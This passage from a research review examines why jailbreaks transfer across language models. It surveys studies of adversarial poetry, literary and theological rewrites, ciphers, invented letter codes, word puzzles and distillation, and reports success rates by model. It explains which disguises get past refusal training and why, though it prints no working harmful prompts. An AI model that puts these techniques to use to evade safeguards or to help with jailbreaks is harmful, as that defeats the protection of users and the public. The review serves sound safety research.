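The broadest test of one disguise across many models uses poetry. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) sent harmful requests written as verse to 25 models from nine companies. They sent each prompt to each model once, without adapting it or retrying after a refusal, so the study is a cleaner test of transfer than AutoBreach, which uses ten attempts.

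The 20 poems written by hand, in English and Italian, got unsafe answers 62% of the time on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20, while GPT-5 nano gave none.

No poem worked on every model. The two most successful, both about computer attacks, each worked on 21 of the 25 models (84%). The least successful worked on six.

Bisconti and colleagues don't report success rates for prose versions of their 20 hand-written poems, so we can't tell how much the verse helped. Their larger experiment compares prose and verse versions of the same requests. They had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite 1,200 harmful prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by MLCommons, as English verse, using the same instruction for every prompt. The table gives the average success rates for each company's models, with the averages for hand-written poems calculated from the results for individual models.

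| Company | Benchmark prompts in prose | Same prompts in verse | Hand-written poems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 72% | 92% |
| Mistral AI | 22% | 71% | 87% |
| Google | 9% | 66% | 88% |
| Qwen | 6% | 62% | 80% |
| Moonshot AI | 6% | 52% | 75% |
| Meta | 8% | 47% | 70% |
| xAI | 12% | 35% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 2% | 9% | 26% |
| Anthropic | 2% | 5% | 30% |
| All 25 models | 8% | 43% | 62% |

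On average, the verse prompts succeeded about five times as often as the prose ones. The largest increase, the 18-fold one that Bisconti and colleagues emphasize, was on a single model, Qwen3-Max, where the success rate rose from 2.93% to 55.44%.

Bisconti and colleagues predicted that verse would raise the success rate in every company's models, and each company's average did rise. But on Claude Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 2.27% in prose to 0.60% in verse. Calling verse "universal" also obscures how much the companies differed. DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers to most of the verse prompts, while Anthropic's did so for about one in twenty.

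The experiment had no control in which DeepSeek-R1 rewrote the same prompts as ordinary prose, without rhyme or metaphor. We therefore can't tell how much of the increase came from poetry and how much from different wording or a longer prompt.

Three open models judged the answers, and an answer counted as unsafe if at least two of them labeled it unsafe. All three were also among the models tested, and one, DeepSeek-R1, had written the verse. Their instructions were to label an answer unsafe if it willingly engaged with a harmful request, even if it gave no working method.

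Five people checked some of these judgements, providing 2,100 labels for 600 answers, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement with the model judges. They describe the human-checked sample elsewhere as 5% of all answers, but 600 is only about 1% of the roughly 60,000 in the experiment. They also call their success rates a likely lower bound, but acknowledge that model judges tend to label too many answers unsafe, which would make the true rates lower than reported.

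The comparison between prose and verse is more reliable than the absolute rates, because the same judges assessed the answers to both. It could still be biased if the judges were more likely to misjudge answers to poems.

### Does verse count as wordplay?

Rhyme and metre don't hide what a request means. In Bisconti and colleagues' harmless sample poem, a baker guards a secret oven, and the last lines ask how to make a layered cake. The word "cake" is spelled normally, so the reader has nothing to decode. If the poem had asked about "the pale dust that falls between the miller's stones", the reader would have to work out that this means flour, as in a riddle.

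Verse is therefore wordplay only when it replaces the revealing words. A follow-up from the same research group, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026), suggests that this replacement accounts for much of verse's effect. Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues changed individual features of 30 pairs of poems and prose prompts and gave the altered versions to a small open model, Qwen3-14B.

When Sorokoletova and colleagues took the rhyme out of 30 poems that had worked, the model refused 5 of them. When they added rhyme to 30 prose prompts that the model had refused, 7 succeeded. But in all seven, adding rhyme had also replaced words that commonly trigger refusals with rhyming synonyms. The researchers then moved the harmful terms from the prose prompts into the poems. They report that this changed whether the answers were safe, whereas swapping in fairly neutral words did not.

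They conclude that no single poetic device is necessary or sufficient, and that the effect of unusual features accumulates as harmful words disappear. In one example, the poem still worked after they removed most of its poetic features but kept a metaphor. The model refused once they removed nearly all of them. These tests are small and cover only one model, but they fit the results from WordGame, where hiding one word sharply reduced refusals.

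A simple classifier that used the model's attention patterns distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. It was only about 66% accurate at predicting whether an answer would be safe, for both verse and prose. The poems therefore seem to work for some reason other than the model confusing verse with prose.

### Checking a study without its poems

Bisconti and colleagues withheld the hand-written poems for safety reasons, since publishing them would have given readers working jailbreaks. As a result, outsiders can't check whether each poem asks for the same thing as the original request, how much of the harmful wording it keeps, or whether the models would have refused the request in prose.

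The missing prose comparison could matter a great deal. Sorokoletova and colleagues also used 20 hand-labelled pairs of poems and prose prompts, which cover the same four risk areas as the withheld poems and may include them. Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to seven of these poems and six of the prose versions. On the automatically converted prompts, it gave unsafe answers to 46.92% in verse and 10.44% in prose.

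The first comparison used only 20 pairs and one model, so it can't rule out a large effect with other requests or models. It does show that a high success rate for a set of poems doesn't prove that verse was responsible.

The converted prompts are easier to check because they come from an existing benchmark. Other researchers could rewrite the same requests themselves and see whether the effect holds. Independent testers could check the hand-written poems through private access, without the poems being released publicly.

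Queiroz (2025) makes a similar criticism of the secrecy in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, an essay that reports no experiment. Queiroz argues that researchers should test Portuguese separately because its grammar and poetic traditions differ from those of English and Italian, and that they should control metre, rhyme and line breaks individually. It remains unknown whether Portuguese verse would be more or less effective.

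Queiroz also objects to using language models both to write the poems and to judge the answers, and calls for independent replication. The essay's complaint that there are no detailed results by model or type of risk is harder to accept, because Bisconti and colleagues report both.

Better writing might also change the results. In eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks*, Bisconti says that he and five colleagues wrote the poems and that the results may be understated "because we are bad poets". The group planned a public challenge to attract better poets.

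### Is there a trick for every model?

A model that refuses harmful requests written as verse may still comply when they are disguised in another literary form. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales*, placed harmful content inside 40 short science-fiction stories and asked models for a literary analysis. The average success rate was 71.3% across the 25 models from the poetry study and Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

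The difference is clearest in OpenAI's models. GPT-5 and its two smaller versions had given unsafe answers to at most 10% of the hand-written poems, but every OpenAI model gave them to at least 35% of the stories. This supports the weakest sense of "universal", in which each model has some vulnerability but not necessarily the same one.

The stories test more than disguise, though, because they contained some of the harmful material. A model could give an unsafe answer partly by repeating or expanding what it had just read. Like the hand-written poems, the stories also have no reported comparison with plain requests.

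The closest work to a replication on 2026 models is *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group. The researchers tested 31 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. They used a language model to rewrite benchmark requests in five literary or scholarly styles, such as bureaucratic jargon, theological debate and stream of consciousness. Each prompt also asked the target model to interpret or translate something.

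The average success rate was 3.84% for the plain requests and about 55% for the rewritten ones. Theological debate was the most effective style, at 64.68%, and stream of consciousness the least, at 36.83%. Queiroz had suggested that experimental prose might disguise requests better than verse. The stream-of-consciousness result gives that idea little support, although this study did not test verse.

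Every model gave some unsafe answers, but the rates again varied widely:

| Model | Success rate of rewritten requests |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.2% |
| Grok 4.20 | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 81.0% |

Galisai and colleagues told their judges to label an answer unsafe when in doubt. This probably raised the share of answers labeled unsafe, and it may have raised it more for rewritten requests, since a discussion of a theological debate is harder to classify than a plain refusal. The results are good evidence that rewording still affects recent models, but they aren't a replication of the poetry study, and no one seems to have independently tested verse on 2026 models yet.

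Fixed codes have done far worse in recent testing. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six fixed templates on two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, using 7,826 harmful requests. Three templates used Base64, a character cipher or splitting the request into pieces. The other three used sample answers, role-play or the format of an encyclopedia article.

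Of 46,956 attempts on each model, Franco confirmed 80 successes on Opus 4.8 (0.17%) and 17 on Fable 5 (0.04%). Even if all 80 had come from one template, that template would have worked on only about 1% of the requests. So none of the three codes could have been close to universal on either model.

Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful, a much stricter standard than Galisai and colleagues used. One of the five rated only 20% of the candidate answers harmful. The strict judging accounts for some of the difference between the studies, but other methods still succeeded under it. TAP succeeded on 8.52% of requests with Opus 4.8 and 5.02% with Fable 5, although it had several chances per request and each fixed template had only one.

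A method that rewrites each request can also work very differently on two versions of a company's model. When an attacking model reworded requests to be more persuasive, without seeing any answers first, it succeeded on 0.42% of requests with Fable 5 and 7.63% with its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so part of the increase may come from better prompts. He did not run the fixed templates on Fable 5.1, so we don't know whether its resistance to codes changed too.

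## Why would the same trick work on models from different companies?

Companies train their models separately, yet some of the disguises in the previous section worked on models from nearly all of them. The models must have something in common. The table lists four possible explanations and the pattern of results to expect if each is correct.

| Explanation | What the models share | Expected pattern |
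|---|---|---|
| Similar reading skills | Pretraining text, much of it probably from the same public sources | A code works only on models that can read it |
| Similar gaps in refusal training | The kinds of harmful request that developers include | A readable disguise works on every model until a developer trains against it |
| Similar internal representations | The way the models group requests by meaning | Prompts transfer best between models that group even harmless requests alike |
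| Training on one another's outputs | Answers written by one company's model and used to train another's | A model shares the weaknesses of the model it imitated |

These explanations overlap. Two models probably come to represent requests in similar ways if they learn from similar text or if one imitates the other's answers. Reading skill and refusal gaps correspond to separate factors in the earlier formula for a jailbreak's success. A disguise transfers only if the second model both decodes it and doesn't refuse.

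### Similar models, similar weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested the third explanation on 20 open models: seven Llama, seven Gemma and six Qwen. They applied 33 existing jailbreaks to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model. The jailbreaks included ROT13, Base64, vowel removal, role-play, persuasion and optimized strings, but no puns or homophones.

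A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT method described earlier. Angell and colleagues then calculated two quantities for each prompt on each model:

strength = average of the ten scores

success = highest of the ten scores

A prompt counted as successful if the highest score among its ten answers was at least 0.5. For nearly a fifth of the prompts, the highest and lowest scores were as far apart as possible, so a test with one answer per prompt could easily miss a weakness.

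To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded how each model represented the last token, 80% of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest representations in each model. They then calculated:

similarity = neighbour links found in both models / neighbour links found in either model

Suppose the two nearest neighbours of "How long should I knead dough?" in one baking assistant are a question about yeast and a question about gluten. In another assistant, they are the same yeast question and a question about pizza. The assistants share one of three distinct neighbours, so their similarity on this question is 1/3. This measure works even if the two models split text into different tokens.

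Angell and colleagues next asked how well a prompt's strength on one model, the source, predicted its success on another, the target. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means strength on the source perfectly separates the prompts that succeeded from those that failed.

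No pair of highly similar models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. In a talk about the study, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose. It was tighter among the six of the 20 models with at least 14 billion parameters, but those six form only 15 pairs.

All four explanations predict this correlation. Models from the same family tended to be more similar, and Angell pointed out that they may share training data or have learned from one another. They probably also share reading skills and refusal training. The researchers chose the 80% point because it predicted transfer best, so the relationship looks somewhat stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

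A high AUROC doesn't mean that many prompts transferred, either. Two models could agree about which prompts work partly because neither can read ROT13.

At the talk, a questioner objected that a model just before refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless instructions almost identically but refuse very differently. Angell accepted that someone could construct such a counterexample. The study didn't test this case, because all 20 of its models had been through safety training, but the counterexample shows that similar representations of harmless text can't be enough for jailbreaks to transfer.

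### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues looked for a cause by making pairs of models more similar and checking whether transfer increased. They did this through distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another (the teacher). Qwen 2.5 7B learned from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B from Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 2.5 14B from Gemma 2 27B.

Each student trained on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. The researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals so it would keep refusing plain harmful requests. No student saw how its teacher responded to a harmful request.

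Similarity rose most in one pair, from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours to about 59. It rose by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. After these increases, jailbreaks that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs, however strictly the researchers defined "strong". Angell described these gains as perhaps "a little bit marginal", though larger for the largest pair.

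Distillation changed the student but not the prompts or the teacher. It could therefore change which prompts worked on the student, but it could not make any prompt more effective on the teacher.

If ten disguised questions about flour work on a student and four of them also work on its teacher, the transfer rate is 40%. If the student then learns to refuse five of the six questions that failed on the teacher, the rate rises to four out of five, or 80%, although the teacher is no more vulnerable than before.

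A student model can evidently inherit its teacher's resistance as well as its vulnerabilities, though the paper emphasizes the vulnerabilities. In Angell's example, AIM, a well-known role-play prompt, had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen 2.5 7B but was weak on Llama 3.1 8B. AIM became much less effective on Qwen after Qwen learned from Llama's harmless answers.

A second experiment gives better evidence that similarity helps an attacker. The researchers optimized new strings against each student, before and after distillation, and tested them on the teacher. The strings from the distilled students transferred better in every pair. Angell reports that the gain was small for the smallest models and reached roughly 50% or more for the larger ones.

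Even this doesn't prove that similarity was responsible. Each student had only one teacher, so we can't tell whether imitating that particular model mattered or whether any further training would have had the same effect. When a questioner raised this about the AIM result, Angell said there wasn't enough evidence to tell which explanation was right.

The experiment also comes closest to testing whether models inherit weaknesses from one another's outputs. It shows that harmless answers from one company's model can change which jailbreaks work on another's. How much this contributes to transfer between commercial models depends on what their developers train them on, which the experiment doesn't address.

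### Role-play transfers better than codes

Angell and colleagues' study appeared in 2026 under a new title, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. Its abstract reports, as a qualitative result, that persona-style jailbreaks "transfer far more often than cipher-based prompts", but gives no rates. In his talk, Angell likewise said that persona prompts were the most successful and transferable, ahead of ciphers and optimized strings.

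Across these 20 models and 33 jailbreaks, codes were less portable than role-play, which counts against the claim that wordplay is the most portable kind of jailbreak.

Angell uses "persona" broadly. His examples include hypothetical situations and requests reworded to cite an authority or an educational purpose, so the comparison is largely between ordinary language and scrambled text. But persona prompts are far from universal. AIM, among the most successful jailbreaks in the study, worked very well on only three to six of the 20 models.

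The abstract suggests that prompts in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of individual models. A simpler explanation is that many of the 20 models couldn't read the ciphers. Angell's example of a request written without vowels supports this. The model identified the request as one about controlling another computer but gave ordinary advice about logging in remotely.

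Reading skill alone could produce the difference. Suppose two baking assistants each answer half of the forbidden questions they understand, but one understands 90% of questions with reversed words such as "ruolf" (flour) and the other understands 20%.

| Assistant (invented numbers) | Understands reversed words | Reversed question works | Reworded question works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reader | 90% | 45% | 50% |
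| Weak reader | 20% | 10% | 50% |

Reversal seems to transfer badly, while rewording in plain English transfers perfectly. Yet the assistants have exactly the same weakness in their refusal training.

Differences in reading skill may also explain part of the conflict with AutoBreach, whose rules transferred somewhat better than role-playing prompts to Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Those two models were among the most capable of their time, and the rules had already worked on one of them, whereas the 20 open models include several with three billion parameters or fewer. A fairer comparison would first test each model on harmless requests in the same codes, then measure transfer only among the models that could read them.

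### Why image attacks didn't transfer

Attacks on models that accept pictures show that a jailbreak can work on one model and fail on almost all others. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 open models of this kind. They adjusted an image until it made a model comply with harmful requests. The image always worked on the model under attack but almost never on any other, even when both contained the same language model. Images optimized against eight models at once worked on all eight but on none outside the group.

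Transfer improved only when the models were nearly identical. In one test, the models started from the same components and differed only in some extra training data. The jailbreak image raised the rate of answers that were both harmful and helpful from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Training the attacked model for longer on the same data removed most of the effect.

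Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on the input can transfer between models because every model receives the same input, whereas attacks on a model's internal representation usually can't. They count image attacks as the second kind because each model has its own component for converting a picture into numbers that its language model can use.

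They prove the point for a simplified model whose output is:

output = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the representation of input x, and w is a list of weights that turns it into an output, such as a baking assistant's tendency to refuse. One assistant represents a question about flour as (2, 1) and has weights (1, 0), so its output is 2. A second assistant stores the same numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 2), and has weights (0, 1), so its output is also 2.

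Suppose writing "ruolf" changes the first assistant's representation to (0, 1). The second assistant's representation then becomes (1, 0), and both outputs fall to 0. Suppose instead that an attacker leaves the text unchanged and subtracts 2 from the first number in each representation. The first assistant's output falls to 0, but the second assistant's representation becomes (−1, 2) and its output is still 2.

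Gupta and colleagues also calculated what happens when one model's representation is a random rotation of the other's. With H numbers in each representation, the best internal attack on the first model has an effect on the second whose average size, as a fraction of the original, is about:

√(2 / (πH))

For a representation of 4,096 numbers, the length used in Llama 3 8B, that is just over 1%. The effect is also as likely to push the second model's output in the wrong direction as in the right one.

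The proof assumes that the two models respond identically to every input, so it follows that text attacks transfer perfectly. Models from different companies don't behave identically, and in experiments text attacks transferred much less consistently. Gupta and colleagues optimized text strings against two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues mainly used. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%. The strings seemed to transfer better to models built on the same language model as the ones attacked.

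A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, attributes the transfer of text attacks to a shared tokenizer. A shared tokenizer can't be the whole reason, because the same prompt can work on models with different tokenizers. Those models receive the same characters, even if their tokenizers split a reversed word like "ruolf" into different pieces.

The proof doesn't contradict Angell and colleagues, even though it allows text attacks to transfer between models whose representations don't line up, because similarity is defined differently in the two papers. The neighbour measure ignores rotation, so the two assistants above would get a perfect score of 1. Whether a text disguise transfers probably depends more on whether two models group requests the same way than on whether they store them as the same numbers.

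### Strings fitted too closely to one model

An input that jailbreaks one model won't necessarily jailbreak another, and machine-optimized strings are one example. In *Guiding not Forcing*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimized strings on one Llama model and tested them on seven other models. The usual method optimizes a string to produce one exact form of answer. They argued that this ties the string to the way the original model tends to respond, and compared the method with one that uses a looser target.

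| Strings fitted to | Target answer | Success on that model | Average success on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Exact | 31.5% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Looser | 85.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Exact | 50.8% | 20.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | Looser | 77.8% | 49.9% |

The Llama 3 results don't clearly support the explanation. Success rose about 2.7-fold both on Llama 3 and on the other models, so the new strings may have transferred better simply because they were stronger. The Llama 2 results support the explanation better, because success rose 1.5-fold on Llama 2 and 2.4-fold on the other models.

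The averages also combine very different results for different targets. The looser strings fitted to Llama 3 succeeded about 88% of the time on Qwen2 and Vicuna, which Yang and colleagues describe as having weaker defences, but only 13.5% of the time on GPT-4. Success evidently depends on the strength of the target's refusal training as well as on how the attacker made the string.

These results suggest another possible explanation for the second distillation experiment. Angell and colleagues fitted their strings to answers from the distilled student, which had learned to write like its teacher. The strings may have transferred better partly because those answers used wording the teacher was already likely to produce, whether or not the two models shared a deeper flaw.

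Wordplay that a person invents without testing it on a model, such as writing "flower" for "flour", can't depend on how one particular model behaves, though a rule found by trying hundreds of variations on a single model might.

### Different jailbreaks may transfer for different reasons

Jailbreaks don't all work in the same way, which makes a single explanation of transfer less convincing. For optimized strings, the evidence suggests that transfer is linked to the refusal direction. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found that three measures related to that direction correlated strongly with transfer, while similarity in meaning between prompts predicted it only weakly.

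Other jailbreaks may affect refusal less directly. Angell suspects that persona prompts exploit the conflict between being helpful and being harmless, and that researchers haven't found a single cause for why jailbreaks work because there are several.

The forum post *jailbreak steering generalization*, an early account of the experiments by Ball and colleagues described above, gives this view some support. Different jailbreaks caused internal changes that fell into groups, such as personas, fictional settings and changes of style. One jailbreak, which asked for an encyclopedia article, worked well even though it weakened the model's harm signal less than other effective jailbreaks did. The grouping alone is weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because prompts with similar wording would probably cause similar internal changes anyway. The mechanisms may also partly overlap, given the earlier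 finding that countering one type of jailbreak weakens others.

The best explanation therefore depends on the disguise. Codes can transfer because models have similar reading skills, and differences in those skills probably explain many of the failures. But reading skill can't be the whole explanation. Fixed codes almost never worked on Claude Opus 4.8 in Franco's tests, though a model that capable could probably read them. Codes seem to transfer between models that can read them and whose developers haven't yet fixed the weakness.

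Letter games depend less on a model's training data, because the prompt can state the rule. Look-alike symbols usually worked on GPT-4o but rarely on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the best explanation is that gaps in refusal training overlap only partly between companies.

Shared representations are the most plausible explanation for why disguises in natural language, which nearly every chat model can read, work across models. Refusal training also seems to have a large effect on how many of these disguised requests get through, since requests written as verse succeeded at very different rates on different companies' models.

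Puns and homophones could behave like either codes or reworded requests. "Flower" is an ordinary word, and the prompt doesn't need to state a rule for decoding it, so it might transfer as easily as other natural language among models that recognize the substitution. It would fail on models that take it literally, just as a code would fail on models that couldn't read it.

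## Does greater skill with language make a model easier or harder to fool?

Greater skill with language can make a model easier or harder to fool. A more skilled model is more likely to understand a disguised request, but it is also better able to recognize that it should refuse.

### Why risk can rise and then fall

Suppose a baking assistant decodes a share s of the questions that write "flour" as "ruolf", and refuses a share r of the questions it decodes. If we leave out the usefulness of its answers, the last factor in the earlier formula, the disguise succeeds at this rate:

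success = s × (1 − r)

If r stays the same, every improvement in decoding makes the assistant easier to fool. If r grows along with s, the success rate can rise and then fall. The table shows three invented cases: the assistant always refuses half of what it decodes, its refusals keep pace with its decoding (r = s), or its refusals lag and catch up late (r = s³).

| Questions decoded | Success if it always refuses half | Success if refusals keep pace | Success if refusals lag |
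|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 10% |
| 30% | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 44% |
| 70% | 35% | 21% | 46% |
| 90% | 45% | 9% | 24% |

If refusals keep pace with decoding skill, the riskiest assistant is one that decodes half the disguised questions. If refusals lag, the riskiest assistant decodes about 63% of them, and the peak risk is nearly twice as high. Those who argue that skill is dangerous and those who argue that it protects could therefore both be right, about models at different skill levels.

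An attacker can also make a skilled assistant easier to fool by choosing a harder disguise. An assistant that decodes 90% of reversed words may decode only half of the words in a harder code, which can put it back on the riskiest part of the curve.

A more skilled model probably also gives better answers once it has been jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) compared models' accuracy on standard tests with and without a jailbreak. On four of five tests, more capable models lost less accuracy.

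### Codes that only strong models could read

Most of the early evidence comes from the range where greater skill makes a model easier to fool. In their 2023 cipher study, "GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe", Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-4 could converse in codes that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not handle. They also tested six other models of the time, including Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2. All six gave valid answers when the prompt only pretended to use a code. Only Claude 2 could hold a conversation in ASCII, the standard numbers that computers use for characters, and none could use the Caesar cipher.

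The Caesar cipher would therefore have failed on those six models however weak their refusal training was. This supports the idea that poor decoding protects weaker models, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was worse at refusing requests it could decode.

Standard codes allow only a coarse test of how skill affects vulnerability, because a model can either read a given code or not. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) uses invented codes of adjustable difficulty. A bijection is a one-to-one mapping, here between letters and their replacements. The more letters a code replaces, the further it is from ordinary English and the harder it is to follow.

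With Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the attacks' success rate rose and then fell as the code became harder. When the code changed few letters, the models could follow it but often refused. As it changed more letters, refusals fell to zero and more attacks succeeded. With the hardest codes, the answers became incoherent or unhelpful, and no attacks succeeded. Each model's refusal training stayed the same throughout, so it can't explain the change.

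The main results cover 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The table compares the invented codes with 11 known ones, such as Morse code and leetspeak. For the known codes, a request counts as a success if any of the 11 worked.

| Model | Invented codes | Tries allowed | Any of 11 known codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82% | 20 | 40% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78% | 20 | 28% |
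| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 20 | 21% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 36 | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 40 | 28% |

The judging was strict, since people reviewed every answer that a model judge had marked unsafe and removed the false alarms. But the table's success rates come from repeated tries, and a single try worked less than half as often on every model.

Huang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to these codes. They base this on a smaller test with 35 requests and six tries each, in which the attack's peak success rate tended to be highest on the most capable model in a family. In the table, however, GPT-4o resisted the codes slightly better than GPT-4o mini, even though the attack had more tries, and Claude 3 Opus resisted them slightly better than the smaller Haiku. The GPT-4o figure may understate its weakness, because the attack used equally difficult codes on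 both GPT models and a harder code might have worked better against GPT-4o.

Gemini models didn't fit the rise and fall. Attacks on them kept getting more successful as the codes got easier, with no turning point.

The results for the known codes are also mixed. Their success rate was highest on Haiku, lower on Opus and lowest on Sonnet, but it was higher on GPT-4o than on GPT-4o mini. The Claude models may have been past the skill level at which these codes work best, or Anthropic may have trained some of them better.

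### Does a hard code distract the model?

Huang and colleagues attribute their results to what they call computational overload. A model that has to translate a request, work out an answer and translate it back may have too little computation left to detect that the request is harmful. They support this by showing that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell steadily as the code got harder.

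They present this explanation as a departure from mismatched generalization, the idea that refusal training never covered such text, but the experiment doesn't separate the two. If mismatched generalization is right, refusals should also fall as a code replaces more letters, even if the model has computation to spare, because the request looks less like the plain ones in refusal training.

Being able to decode a request doesn't seem to be enough for a model to recognize it as harmful. When other copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the coded conversations for harm, the attack's success rate fell by only 10 percentage points, from 73.8%. The checkers were as skilled as the model under attack and didn't have to answer the request, so if they missed the harm because they were overloaded, reading the code must have been enough to overload them.

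### Hidden words in puzzles

*PUZZLED*, by Yelim Ahn and Jaejin Lee, tested three familiar word puzzles on five models from 2024 and 2025. The researchers used all 520 AdvBench requests and had GPT-4o score the answers from 1 to 10, counting 7 or more as a success. Anagrams succeeded on 96.5% of requests with GPT-4.1 and 86.7% with GPT-4o. Word searches succeeded on 94.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 87.7% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Crosswords succeeded on 92.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 91.5% with GPT-4.1. Each puzzle type averaged a success rate above 75% across the five models.

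The next table compares the best puzzle type for each model with some of the study's other disguises. The paper gives three different averages for the puzzles (88.8%, 88.5% and 85.1%), and the figures in the table average 88.8%.

| Disguise | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best puzzle type | 74% | 87% | 97% | 92% | 94% |
| Request wrapped in program code | 33% | 53% | 89% | 41% | 5% |
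| Reversed text | 11% | 4% | 3% | 18% | 83% |
| Words drawn with characters | 33% | 7% | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Pretend cipher from the 2023 study | 2% | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8% |

Ahn and Lee suggest that models with stronger safety filters may be more vulnerable to attacks that exploit their reasoning. The best example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, where crosswords worked on 92% of requests and no other disguise in the study worked on more than 41%.

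The study doesn't test this explanation, because it neither measures nor varies the strength of each model's filters. A simpler explanation is that the puzzles worked least often on Llama because it is the smallest of the five models and probably solved the fewest. But skill can't explain the whole table either, because words drawn with characters worked most often on Llama and hardly ever on GPT-4.1, the reverse of the pattern for puzzles. GPT-4.1 may have been worse at reading the drawings or better at refusing what they spelled, and we can't tell which from the success rate alone.

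The last row shows how quickly a trick can stop working. In 2023, the pretend cipher got unsafe answers from GPT-4 about 71% of the time, on a different set of requests. It requires no decoding, so the drop on these models probably comes from better refusal training, not a change in reading skill.

### How well do models handle wordplay now?

Whether poor decoding still protects a model depends on the model. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) gave 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model small enough to fit on a home computer. It answered 67% of all clues correctly and 88% of the science clues, but only 58% of the wordplay clues, its lowest score for any type of question. The scoring was strict about wording, so the true rates are probably a little higher.

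That 58% is weak evidence about the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 95–96% of two samples of 300 clues, although Noever and McKee don't report its score on wordplay separately.

Models differ more on harder puzzles. Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) built *PUZZLING-BENCH* from puzzles that hobbyists had written for one another on Puzzling Stack Exchange, and tested nine models on 255 of them. The table gives the share solved in the three categories closest to jailbreak disguises.

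| Model | Wordplay (44 puzzles) | Riddles (89) | Ciphers (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 86% | 84% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69% | 62% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 67% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 66% | 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 54% | 66% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48% | 54% | 36% |
| Grok 4.7 | 44% | 66% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 51% | 13% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16% | 29% | 13% |

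With only 15 cipher puzzles, each is worth about seven percentage points, so small differences in the last column mean nothing. The comparison between Claude generations is also uneven, because the older models had no limit on their reasoning while the newer ones ran at medium effort.

These scores probably understate how well the models would decode a jailbreak. The puzzles are meant to be hard, and the solver often has to work out which code the author used, but an attacker wants the model to succeed and can supply the rule or extra hints. On puzzles that came with the author's hints, removing them reduced GPT-6.1 Sol's score from 55% to 45% and Claude Opus 5.5's from 50% to 35%.

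The strongest models have nearly mastered the British cryptic crossword, a demanding form of wordplay. Each clue combines a definition with a word game, both disguised as an ordinary phrase. In "Bloom reportedly needed for bread (5)", the definition is "needed for bread", and "reportedly" signals that the answer sounds like a word for a bloom. The answer is "flour", which sounds like "flower".

In *DARMOK*, Chatterjee (2026) tested models on the seven puzzles from the 2026 *Times* Crossword Championship in London. GPT-6 Astra attempted each puzzle three times, each time from a single prompt, and completed all 21 runs without an error. Claude Fable 5 completed 19 and failed the other two because a safety classifier, a separate filter that screens for harmful content, refused a harmless crossword.

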